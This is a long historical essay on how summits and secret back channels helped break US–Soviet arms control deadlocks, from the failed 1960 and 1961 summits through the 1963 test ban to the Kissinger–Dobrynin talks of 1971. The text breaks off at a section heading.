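# Leaders' summits and secret channels in breaking arms control deadlocks

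## Why arms talks stall and what leaders can add

Arms control means that states that may one day fight each other agree to limit the weapons they hold, build or test. Official delegations usually negotiate these agreements over a long period, and the talks often stall. Presidents and party leaders have then sometimes stepped in, either by meeting in person or by sending a trusted aide to talk privately with the other side. American and Soviet leaders did this repeatedly between 1960 and 1991. American presidents later tried versions of it with Iran, North Korea and China, and by 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were discussing artificial intelligence as well as older subjects.

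Deadlock here means a negotiation in which neither delegation can move on the central issue under its existing instructions, even if the delegates are willing to. The front channel is the official talks, which accredited delegations conduct under written instructions. A back channel is a private line between governments that the public and most of their own officials don't know about. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, likens such lines to black markets and distinguishes them from Track 2 talks, in which private experts or former officials meet without authority to commit anyone. A summit is an in-person meeting of heads of state or government. Afterwards each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other side has not signed.

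### How an official negotiation works

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are a good case for studying how arms negotiations work, because so many of the working papers are now public. The first round, SALT I, ran from November 1969 to May 1972, mostly in Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, but he did not have the authority to decide what to offer. US departments had to agree on a position, through what is called the interagency process, before he could present it to the Soviets.

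The main forum for SALT was the Verification Panel, a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume of SALT I documents, the panel met nearly fifty times, and the delegation received its instructions in seventeen presidential decision memoranda. The National Security Council's minutes of a *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) record an hour-long session in the White House Situation Room on 8 December. Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and Smith's agency attended, along with the Attorney General and the president's science adviser. They rejected the delegation's recommendation on "non-limited nuclear systems" and asked a working group to find a better name for them.

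Delegations bargain over a text under instructions from their governments. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains a US–Soviet draft of 13 November 1975, from the second round of talks, SALT II. Agreed provisions appear as ordinary sentences, while rival wordings stand side by side in square brackets, with a small 1 for the American version and a small 2 for the Soviet one. Some brackets enclose a single word, such as "heavy" before "bomber", but others mark more serious disputes. In a footnote, the Soviet delegation rejected one American paragraph on counting missiles with several warheads "on instructions of the Soviet Government as unacceptable". American negotiators could not resolve that dispute by persuading the delegates in the room. Even the word "Agreement" in the title was provisional, because the two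 governments had yet to decide what form the document would take.

An agreement's form affects its ratification, meaning the domestic approval it needs to take effect or survive, whether or not the law requires a vote. SALT I produced a treaty on missile defence and, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, an executive agreement on offensive missiles. The Nixon administration took both to Congress. Negotiators therefore bargain with their own side as well as with their foreign counterparts, which political scientists call a two-level game.

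A few weapons terms recur. An ICBM is a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile. The 1975 draft set the range threshold at 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. An SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The early agreements counted launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. MIRVs are multiple warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target, and throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry. An ABM, or anti-ballistic missile, is meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Ronald Reagan launched in the 1980s, was a missile defence programme, partly based in space.

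### Four causes of deadlock

According to the University of Cambridge's account of her book on deadlocks, the political scientist Amrita Narlikar argues that anyone trying to break a deadlock should investigate its causes before proposing a solution. This is sound advice for arms control because leaders can do a great deal about some causes and very little about others.

Differences between the two sides' arsenals are the most technical cause. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, in May 1972 the United States had 1,054 operational ICBMs and none under construction, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 built or being built. But the Americans led in warheads because they were fitting MIRVs to their missiles, and they also led in long-range bombers. Requiring equal numbers of launchers would therefore have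 produced a quite different balance from requiring equal numbers of warheads.

Geography made counting weapons harder. Soviet negotiators wanted to call "strategic" any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental systems, which left out the weapons at their own forward bases. Both definitions were defensible, and each excluded weapons that its sponsor wanted to keep. More expertise does not settle such a dispute, because somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

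Disagreement inside each government is harder for outsiders to see. A delegation's written instructions are often a compromise between departments, and asking for new ones reopens the dispute. Stephen Croker's study of the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that did not fit neatly into either side's categories, traced negotiations "within and without the government" together. On inspection alone, Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, negotiators had to make the checks effective, protect state and commercial secrets, hold down costs, avoid the need for new laws and appease "idiosyncratic stakeholders". A department can easily insist on a safeguard that another finds intolerably intrusive.

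Fear of looking weak can also stall talks. *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2018) models this fear as a game in which each of two hostile states either proposes talks or waits. If both propose, each gets 8 points. If only one proposes, it gets 6 and the other gets 10, because the proposer looks desperate and the side that waited can hold out for more. If both wait, each loses 1 point, which represents the danger of an accidental attack, and they play again, with future points worth nine-tenths as much.

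Each side would like the other to go first, and neither can credibly promise to wait for ever, so both gamble on whether to propose or wait. Let *p* be the chance that a player waits in a given round, and *V* the value of the whole game to each player. Proposing is worth 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Waiting is worth *p*(−1 + 0.9*V*) + 10(1 − *p*). A player will gamble only if the two are equal, and both equal *V*, which gives *p* = 2/3. There is then only about a 56 per cent chance that somebody proposes in any round, and each side can expect 6.67 points, although 8 were available to both. The payoffs are invented, and the game was designed with the United States and North Korea in mind, but the same problem arises wherever moving first is a disadvantage. A larger penalty for waiting leaves both players better off in this game, because it makes them propose sooner.

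The fourth cause is that delegations lack the authority to make some trades. An arms negotiator can exchange silos for submarine tubes if the instructions allow it, but cannot offer a commercial treaty or a concession in another region. Making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another is called linkage, and the Office of the Historian concludes that Nixon and Kissinger valued SALT partly as a means to it. Linkage can break a deadlock, but it can also block talks. In August 1968, Washington and Moscow had already agreed to begin discussing strategic weapons when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open for another fifteen months.

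### What a back channel or a summit can add

Most obviously, leaders can add authority. Back-channel envoys tend to be closer to the leader than official negotiators, and Wanis-St. John finds that this proximity frees them from restrictive instructions. Nixon gave Kissinger more freedom than he gave his secretary of state, William Rogers. Such an envoy can say what a government would really accept, and can ask the other side "what if?" without making an offer on the record. A leader with two channels can also propose something different in each and compare the replies.

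Leaders also have the authority to make wider bargains. *Deadlocks in International Negotiations*, a 1994 journal article on five deadlocks at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, examines ways to break a deadlock, including package deals and splitting issues. The understanding Washington and Moscow announced in May 1971 used both. Moscow had wanted to limit only missile defences, while Washington had insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. They settled on a permanent treaty on defences, together with some limits on offensive missiles, and left the rest for further talks. The FAS history credits "exchanges at the highest levels" with ending that deadlock.

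A summit adds a personal commitment. Once a president has given his word to a counterpart, his own officials find it harder to reopen the question, and a fixed date forces decisions they might otherwise postpone. Summits also carry political risk for leaders. Wanis-St. John observes that leaders are reluctant to hold meetings that may fail, and he cites as a warning the Camp David summit of July 2000, where the American mediators were overconfident and the failure set off a political crisis for the Israeli government. Leaders can lower that risk by first using a back channel to find out whether a deal is possible.

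These advantages all have drawbacks. An envoy who bypasses the departments also loses the help of their specialists, and may concede something without noticing in a field where the definition of a heavy bomber can fill a long paragraph of competing bracketed text. Private talks may produce only two sets of notes instead of an agreed record, and readouts are no substitute because each government writes its own. Officials who learn of the deal late may resist it. The Israeli army had no part in the first secret Oslo talks with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1993, and a Palestinian negotiator told Wanis-St. John that the army's leaders took a harder line in the next round as a result. Mukharji and Zeckhauser add that one side may open a back channel in bad faith, to gain time while it keeps building weapons.

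### Why secrecy can help rivals settle

In crisis bargaining theory, public threats were long considered more credible than private ones. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a confrontation in which a leader who backs down incurs audience costs, a political penalty at home that grows as the public contest goes on. A leader who accepts this risk shows the adversary that he means what he says. By the same reasoning, a private threat should have little credibility, since nobody at home would know that the leader was bluffing.

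Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, changed one assumption by giving the state that receives a threat a domestic audience too. A public threat is then more believable than a private one, but it also makes giving in more politically damaging for the target, whose own public is watching. In his model these effects can offset each other, so that a private threat of limited credibility compels as well as a fully credible public one, with less risk of a war that neither side wanted. He illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which Theodore Roosevelt's government faced Britain and Canada.

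Other work suggests that private messages carry more information than the older theory allowed. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that even a private threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, which gives governments a reason not to bluff. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested the question on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. They found that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any words did, but that private messages were more precise than public statements.

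These arguments concern threats in a crisis, whereas arms talks mostly involve offers. Kurizaki's point about concessions still applies, because a leader who drops a demand in private can present the final package at home as a bargain rather than a retreat. In Mukharji and Zeckhauser's game, the back channel narrows the gap between the 6 points for speaking first and the 10 for holding out. If secrecy closed the gap entirely, giving each side 8 points, neither would gain by waiting and the stalemate would end in the first round. Secrecy cannot quite close the gap, because the adversary still learns which side spoke first.

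Secrecy also has to hold. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation and can send each other costly private reassurances. These messages make conflict less likely to start but don't shorten one that has begun. If there is even a small chance of a leak, a leaked success can lock in peace, but a leaked failure makes later generations more suspicious and can lock in hostility.

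### How repeated secrecy stores up opposition

Wanis-St. John worries mainly about what happens after secret talks succeed. He studied the Israeli–Palestinian negotiations of 1994 to 1996, which followed the Oslo breakthrough. Israel and the PLO reached six major agreements leading up to the Interim Agreement of September 1995, and they used back and front channels together for five of them. This method kept producing agreements, but it excluded opponents on both sides and gave them time to organise between one partial agreement and the next. The leaders had also done little to prepare their publics, and the Israeli negotiator Uri Savir later spoke of "a detachment from public opinion".

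Wanis-St. John concludes from this that back channels bring early breakthroughs, but that constant reliance on them brings diminishing returns as agreements become harder to carry out. Leaders lose the trust of those they shut out if they implement a secret deal, and of the other side if they don't. Stronger opposition makes secrecy look even more necessary, so leaders go back to it, and eventually it does more harm than good. Wanis-St. John recommends using secrecy early, then reducing it while building public support.

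The argument rests on one exceptionally violent conflict, and Wanis-St. John offers it only as a partial explanation. Leaders may also choose secrecy because a problem is already close to insoluble, in which case secrecy is blamed for failures that would have happened anyway. Pruitt (2008), who studied back channels in several peace processes, is less critical of them. He finds that relying heavily on them can produce "flimsy agreements" with too narrow a base, but that leaders can avoid this by taking the time to build a broad coalition. In arms control, the excluded parties are mostly departments, legislators and allies, who can wait until the ratification debate to object.

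### Four questions for each episode

The cases from 1960 onwards differ in almost everything, including the weapons, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. What was stuck? A quarrel over how to count bombers calls for a different remedy from a leader's fear of speaking first.
2. What moved? A warmer tone is worth something, but new instructions or an agreed sentence in the draft is firmer evidence.
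3. Did the leaders or the channel move it? This is the hardest to answer, because budgets, elections and new weapons change at the same time. The case for the leaders is strongest where the delegations had already tried the same idea and failed, and where the official position shifted soon after the private exchange.
4. Did the result last? The test is whether it survived ratification, the first serious dispute about its meaning, and the departure of the people who made it.

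## The failed summits of 1960 and 1961 and the private letters behind the 1963 test ban

Between 1960 and 1963, American and Soviet leaders tried to break the deadlock in the talks on banning nuclear tests through two summits, messages passed through a Soviet intelligence officer and a magazine editor, and private letters to each other. The treaty they finally signed was much narrower than the one their delegations had been negotiating.

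### Geneva in the spring of 1960

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this put President Eisenhower under great political pressure. American, British and Soviet scientists met that summer to study how to detect violations, and formal talks opened in Geneva in October. Explosions in the atmosphere are fairly easy to detect from a distance, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a licence to spy.

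In February 1960 Washington proposed a "threshold" treaty, which would leave out underground tests too small to identify reliably. Moscow wanted the powers to stop the small tests as well, under a voluntary moratorium. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, discussed their reply in late March. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion* shows that Eisenhower would accept a moratorium of at most two years, despite some opposition within his government. His lawyers had told him that he could commit the country only until 20 January 1961, when his term ended. According to the U.S. State Department's *Supplementary Memorandum of Meeting* (1960), Macmillan preferred to keep the moratorium out of the treaty because the allies had always said they would sign nothing without effective inspection, and because a moratorium inside the treaty would not begin until ratification.

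Macmillan thought the most important open question was the quota, the number of inspections each side would have to accept each year. Leaders were well placed to settle it, because seismologists could estimate how many tremors would go unexplained but not how many foreign visits a secretive state should tolerate. Other disputes remained, including who would sit on the treaty's control commission. Still, according to a memorandum held by the Eisenhower Foundation, Eisenhower told Republican senators on 11 May that he hoped for progress on test inspections at the coming Paris summit, though he warned them not to expect breakthroughs.

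### The collapse in Paris

By then the summit was in trouble. On 1 May a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane near Sverdlovsk, 1,200 miles inside the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had approved one more flight provided it took place by that date.

The chronology published by the U.S. State Department records how Soviet disclosures discredited the American explanation for a missing plane. On 3 May NASA announced that a weather plane had disappeared over Turkey. Two days later Khrushchev revealed that his forces had shot down a spy plane, and Eisenhower's advisers drafted a new statement to fit the weather story. That afternoon Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, cabled that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had mentioned at a reception that they were questioning the pilot, who had parachuted to safety. The administration kept to its story. On 7 May Khrushchev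 announced that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive, and displayed what he said was film from the plane's camera. The State Department then admitted that a spy flight had probably taken place, but denied that anyone in Washington had authorised it. Secretary of State Christian Herter conceded on 9 May that the president had authorised such intelligence gathering in general, and Eisenhower confirmed this two days later.

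The admission was honest, but it made the quarrel harder to settle. As long as Washington blamed subordinates, Khrushchev could condemn the flight and still meet the president. Now he could complain that Eisenhower was defending such flights as policy, and he did so to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in Paris on 15 May, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960). Khrushchev said he would attend the summit only if the United States acknowledged that it had violated Soviet sovereignty, condemned the flights, held those responsible to account and withdrew the threat of more. He left the wording to Washington. De Gaulle said he regretted the incident, but he called espionage inevitable and promised only to pass the message on.

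Eisenhower's interpreter, Vernon Walters, described the opening session in *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974). Khrushchev insisted on speaking first and read his statement so loudly that de Gaulle remarked on the room's excellent acoustics. Eisenhower said the flights would not resume, which met the last of the four conditions, but he refused to apologise. Khrushchev stayed away the next day. After an exchange about whether he should decline in writing, the other three leaders gave up. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, de Gaulle concludes that the summit had never started.

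The failed 1960 summit soon damaged the test ban talks in Geneva. The American offer of a moratorium depended on joint research into detecting underground explosions, which Soviet scientists had been discussing with their Western colleagues. By June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Moscow had disowned its scientists' statements and denied that it planned to take part in the research. Eisenhower had too little time left in office to repair the damage.

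### Was there a deal to lose?

Some of the Americans who were there later decided that Khrushchev had wanted a pretext to end the conference. State Department historians recorded this view in a secret study of July 1983, now in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987* folder. The United States had not changed its position on Berlin, the divided city where Khrushchev wanted to end the Western military presence, and had revived "Open Skies", a proposal for mutual aerial inspection that Moscow detested. These Americans believed that Khrushchev therefore expected to gain nothing from the conference and chose to wreck it for propaganda. Thompson had raised much the same possibility on 7 May, but he also believed that Khrushchev was "really offended and angry".

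The study used only American sources, and some of Khrushchev's behaviour does not fit its account. He told de Gaulle, before leaving Moscow and again in Paris, that the conference should go ahead, and he said he had brought specific proposals. Walters thought the Soviets had gambled on an apology because they expected Macmillan and de Gaulle to press for one, and had no plan for a refusal. More recently, Radchenko (2024), in *The Spirit of Camp David*, accepts that Khrushchev exploited the U-2 incident skilfully but doubts that it destroyed a superpower settlement. Khrushchev could hardly have made the concessions a settlement required, especially over Berlin, while Chinese critics were questioning his revolutionary credentials.

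That argument is persuasive about Berlin but less so about testing, where the two sides already agreed on much of a treaty. Eisenhower and Macmillan had meant to discuss testing with Khrushchev without France, which refused to take part. The three leaders might have settled on a quota, or at least given their delegations a range to work with. They never discussed one, so the evidence shows at most that the summit's failure in Paris removed a chance to make progress on a test ban.

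### Vienna, June 1961

John F. Kennedy proposed a meeting with Khrushchev soon after taking office. It seemed unlikely to happen after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961, but Khrushchev revived the plan in May. Thompson urged Kennedy to go. According to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson, Kremlinologist* (2018), he had watched Eisenhower and Khrushchev together in 1959 and believed the contact had done good. He also predicted that a meeting would temporarily make Moscow more reasonable on issues such as nuclear testing.

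State Department historians called Kennedy "extremely well-prepared" for Vienna, though writers often describe him as badly prepared. He read the records of earlier conversations with Khrushchev, questioned people who had met him, and received an eleven-page paper on his personality and outlook. But nobody had prepared the negotiation. The governments announced the meeting only two weeks beforehand, with no draft agreement to complete. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kennedy had already told the Soviet ambassador he doubted anything on testing or Laos would be ready. His briefing book listed aims such as showing resolve and understanding Khrushchev better, neither of which required Soviet agreement.

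The State Department had also advised Kennedy to leave ideology until the end of the first day, but he opened with it. The two leaders spent the whole first session on the rivalry between their systems and the danger of "miscalculation", a word Khrushchev disliked so much that he said it should be put away. Kennedy, who was in severe pain from a back injury, kept admitting mistakes in American policy, and Khrushchev admitted none in return.

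Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the test ban on the second morning. Khrushchev said he would sign if three-man teams, with one member each from the West, the East and a neutral country, checked compliance. This was no surprise, since the U.S. State Department's *List of Documents* includes a 24 May cable from Moscow on his ideas about three-way control. Kennedy replied that the Senate would reject any treaty without nearly foolproof controls, because the United States did its business in the open. Khrushchev asked whether Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, wasn't secret, and Kennedy said he wished he were. Khrushchev then offered to drop the three-man teams if Washington tied the test ban to complete disarmament, since inspection would then no longer amount to espionage. Kennedy would not accept the linkage unless disarmament could be agreed quickly. Khrushchev also said that three inspections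 a year would be enough and that any more would amount to intelligence gathering.

They were further apart on Berlin. Khrushchev said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, with or without the Americans, and that Western rights of access to the city would then lapse. Kennedy answered that American troops had fought their way to Berlin and that no ally would trust the United States if it let itself be forced out. After lunch he asked for another private talk, in the embassy garden, which went worse. Khrushchev offered a six-month interim agreement, after which American forces would have to leave, and said he would otherwise sign the treaty in December. He had also handed over memoranda on Germany and on testing, which he described to Soviet listeners in a radio report translated by the CIA (1961). The leaders made some progress only on Laos, where they broadly agreed that a ceasefire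 was needed.

### Did Vienna cause the later crises?

Right after the Vienna meeting, Kennedy told the *New York Times* columnist James Reston that it had been the "roughest thing in my life". He thought the Bay of Pigs had persuaded Khrushchev that he was inexperienced and lacked nerve, so Kennedy planned to raise the military budget and send another division to Germany. One of his aides later said that Kennedy had deliberately given Reston a grim account to prepare the public, and privately believed that Khrushchev was bluffing over Berlin. Both accounts may be partly true, since a friend remembered Kennedy reading the Vienna transcripts aloud for weeks.

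Americans mostly had to guess what Khrushchev had concluded. In 1967 Zbigniew Brzezinski, then at the State Department, wrote that Khrushchev had apparently gone home believing that bluster worked. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger, citing a story from a Soviet embassy official, thought Khrushchev had come away with more respect for the president, but neither account is strong evidence.

The Berlin Wall went up in August. At the end of that month Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and in October it exploded a 50-megaton weapon, according to ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. The Cuban missile crisis came sixteen months after Vienna. In *A Different Russia*, the journalist Kalb gives a common account, in which the two leaders left Vienna gloomier and then miscalculated over Berlin and Cuba.

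The argument is strongest for Berlin. Kennedy ordered a military build-up after the meeting, and some scholars think it helped to provoke the Wall. But Khrushchev had been threatening a separate German treaty since 1958, and the collapse of the Paris summit had left that dispute unresolved. Kennedy himself thought the Bay of Pigs, not his conduct in Vienna, had made him look weak. On testing, Khrushchev told him that a ban by itself would matter little to either side's security, which suggests he already held that position. Too much happened between the two-day meeting and the deployment of missiles in Cuba for anyone to trace one to the other. Vienna sharpened an existing confrontation, and it plainly failed to make Moscow more reasonable about testing, which Thompson had hoped it would do.

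### The attorney general and the intelligence officer

Around the time of Vienna, the Kennedys also opened a back channel. Frank Holeman, an American journalist, introduced the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, to Georgi Bolshakov in May 1961, according to Time. Bolshakov was officially a press attaché at the Soviet embassy but worked for military intelligence. In Slate's *JFK's Russian Conspiracy* (2017), the historian Timothy Naftali counts at least 35 meetings between the two men over the next nineteen months. Robert Kennedy spoke with his brother's authority, and Bolshakov could report to Moscow without going through the Soviet foreign ministry.

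In the autumn of 1962 Moscow used this channel to deceive the president. Early in October Bolshakov passed on an assurance that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. Less than two weeks later, according to a column in Jewish World Review, U-2 photographs showed nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. Bolshakov apparently didn't know about them, which made him more convincing. The Kennedys had come to trust him personally, but that gave them no reason to trust the people who sent him his messages.

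On 23 October Bolshakov cabled Moscow that Robert Kennedy and his circle would consider a trade in which Soviet missiles left Cuba and American missiles left Turkey and Italy. The column treats this as the first hint of the eventual settlement. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017), by contrast, attributes the message to intermediaries rather than Robert Kennedy and suggests that it carried an offer the president had not authorised. On 27 October Robert Kennedy took the decisive message to Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who later became Henry Kissinger's partner in another secret channel.

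### Three inspections or eight

That same autumn, informal conversations about the test ban led to a quarrel that lasted for months. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. This was a real concession, since Moscow had rejected inspection altogether in November 1961, but it only returned to the figure he had named in Vienna. Khrushchev thought he was meeting an American request. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov in October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that Dean had mentioned eight to ten.

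Dean gave his own version two months later, after Kuznetsov had repeated the claim at Geneva. In a letter for the conference record (*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*), Dean (1963) wrote that Kuznetsov had asked him in late October whether two or three inspections would be enough, and that he had answered "emphatically no". When they met again just after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev setting a maximum of two or three, and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number.

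Dean then explained what he meant by small. The American formula was one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated at most sixty such tremors a year, which would mean twelve inspections, while the American estimate of about a hundred would mean twenty. Because instruments had improved, Washington could accept about eight or ten instead of twelve. He argued that if inspectors were allowed only three inspections, they would really have one, because they would never dare to use the last and would face a great debate over using the second. Kuznetsov said that in that case there could be no agreement.

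If Dean's account is right, Moscow had heard a clear refusal about six weeks before Khrushchev made his offer. Perhaps Kuznetsov softened it in his report, or Dean's memory grew firmer when he had to defend himself. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had also talked informally with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov about ways of closing the gap, and Moscow may have mistaken his suggestions for official policy. The two sides also disagreed about the kind of inspection. Khrushchev's memorandum offered "invitational" inspections, which the Soviet Union could presumably decline, whereas Dean wanted obligatory ones. Even if both men had said "three", they would have meant different things, and they had no agreed record to check.

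*Towards a Test Ban*, published in The Harvard Crimson in March 1963, reported that Washington had reduced the number of inspections it sought to seven early that year. Moscow stayed at two or three. An FAS newsletter from the same month describes Soviet delegates accusing the Americans of winning major concessions and then frustrating an agreement, and an intense debate in Congress over whether any test ban was desirable. Political scientists call the agreements a side could get approved at home its win-set, and the two sides' win-sets on inspections did not seem to overlap.

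### Letters, an editor and the Moscow talks

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, helped to repair relations between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He had visited Khrushchev in December 1962, partly on an errand for the Vatican, and he returned in April 1963 because Kennedy had asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the misunderstanding had been honest. Khrushchev told Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections by assuring them that this would bring a treaty, that the American reply had made him look foolish, and that he could not go back to them for more. But he agreed to accept Kennedy's explanation and said the next move was up to the president. Cousins could not negotiate the number of inspections, but he could tell Kennedy that the offer of three had caused Khrushchev trouble at home, which the exchanges in Geneva had not conveyed.

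Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that same month proposing to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev's first answer was grudging, but in June he agreed to receive them in July. On 10 June Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington, calling for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and promising not to be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. U.S. State Department summaries show that he and Macmillan exchanged messages in late June about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. A public accusation at that point could easily have ended the mission, and the two leaders discussed how to limit the damage if the news leaked and whether to write to Khrushchev privately.

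On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban confined to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official who had been ambassador to Moscow during the war, arrived two weeks later with the British minister Lord Hailsham. Harriman first asked about a comprehensive ban, but Khrushchev would no longer discuss inspections, so they negotiated the limited one. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but settled for a promise of consultations. Harriman gave up an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and got a clause allowing a party to withdraw. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. Secretary of State Dean Rusk went to Moscow to sign it in early August, according to the U.S. State Department's *June–October 1963* document list. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

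Eisenhower had suggested a limited ban, covering atmospheric tests, in 1959, and the American and British delegations had proposed a similar draft in Geneva in August 1962. The official negotiators had therefore already found the solution, but Moscow had rejected it. Private contact helped Khrushchev accept it without appearing to give in, though the fright over Cuba and his worsening quarrel with China also pushed him towards it. The letters and visits had not produced an agreed number of inspections, but the treaty did not need one because it covered only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

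Reaching agreement in 1963 meant leaving underground tests out of the ban. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a participant in those later talks, the 1963 treaty remained in force but did not limit the size of underground explosions, and the nuclear powers went on testing intensively. Washington and Moscow did not agree on a limit on the size of underground weapons tests until 1974.

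## The Kissinger–Dobrynin channel and the May 1971 agreement

The 1963 test ban did not limit missiles, and the Soviet missile force grew quickly afterward. Washington and Moscow opened SALT in 1969 to address this, but the delegations were deadlocked within about a year. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke the deadlock through a back channel that carried much more than Bolshakov's had. For four months in 1971, they negotiated the outline of an arms agreement without telling the American delegation.

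### Which weapons to limit first

The main dispute was whether to limit ABMs first, as Moscow wanted, or together with offensive missiles, as Washington wanted. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, leaving offensive missiles for later. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* reconstructs the American reasoning from President Nixon's secret office recordings, which captured about a hundred conversations on SALT between February and May 1971.

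The Soviet Union was building ICBMs fast, including the SS-9, which was so large that American planners feared it could destroy U.S. missiles in their silos. The United States had no new missiles to trade, and Nixon and Kissinger would not give up MIRVs, so their best bargaining chip was Safeguard, a planned ABM system that could have grown to twelve sites. The existing Soviet ABM system protected only Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger reasoned that if the United States gave up Safeguard first, the Soviets would have no reason to stop building SS-9s.

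Some American officials argued that a strict limit on defences would remove the pressure to build more missiles to overcome them, so it made sense to accept the ABM agreement and move on. Others wanted to ban MIRVs, which Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected. Newspapers reported these disagreements, so Soviet negotiators could read about them. Congress, meanwhile, was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, and without funding the system would give American negotiators no leverage in Vienna. Nixon met leading senators privately and asked them not to weaken his position during the talks.

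### Why the White House went around its own government

In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, written long afterwards for a joint publication of American and Soviet documents, Kissinger explains why Nixon favored the channel. Nixon wanted to use linkage, whereas the State Department preferred to negotiate each issue on its merits. He also had little patience with the interagency process, which he saw as an obstacle to breakthroughs. According to *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* (Haldeman, 1971), Nixon also told Haldeman, his chief of staff, that communist governments settled national security questions only "at the highest levels".

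The recordings also show less high-minded motives. Nixon and Kissinger thought officials were leaking information to undermine them, and expected supporters of an ABM-only deal to win if the White House did not act first. Nixon distrusted Gerard Smith, his chief SALT negotiator, and feared that Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers would get the credit for an agreement. He often spoke of Kennedy's political gains from the 1963 test ban, which he and Kissinger thought had little strategic value. Garrity and Mahan report that he also suspected Kissinger's views on SALT owed a good deal to a wish to outdo Rogers.

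The wish for credit was plainly also a motive for secrecy. Concerns about leaks and linkage are good reasons to keep a negotiation secret while it lasts, but they don't explain why Nixon was so upset, after the announcement, by a CBS report that Smith and his Soviet counterpart had struck the deal.

### How the channel worked

At his first meeting with Dobrynin, in February 1969, Nixon asked for a direct line between the White House and the Soviet leaders. Kissinger and Dobrynin held their first private conversation on 21 February. According to Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador*, the State Department was not to know about these meetings. At first they mostly exchanged views on Vietnam, Berlin, the Middle East and China. At a lunch on 22 December 1970, Dobrynin complained that their talks were getting nowhere, and he noted that Kissinger became "noticeably agitated".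 They agreed to meet again in early January and try to advance some of the stalled issues.

Kissinger and Dobrynin met at the Soviet embassy or in the Map Room of the White House residence, and each wrote his own account. Dobrynin's accounts are usually longer because the Foreign Ministry and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wanted full reports, while Kissinger could brief Nixon in person. Dobrynin also had specialists in Moscow who knew about the talks. In a cable of 14 February 1971, he told the ministry that Kissinger avoided details for fear of being "caught flat-footed".

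Kissinger rejects the charge that he negotiated without expert help, pointing out that most of the options he took to Dobrynin came from the Verification Panel and other committees, where the departments had already studied them. This is a fair but incomplete answer. When the Soviets made a new counter-offer, he could not ask the departments what was wrong with it, because they did not know it existed.

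### The offer of 9 January

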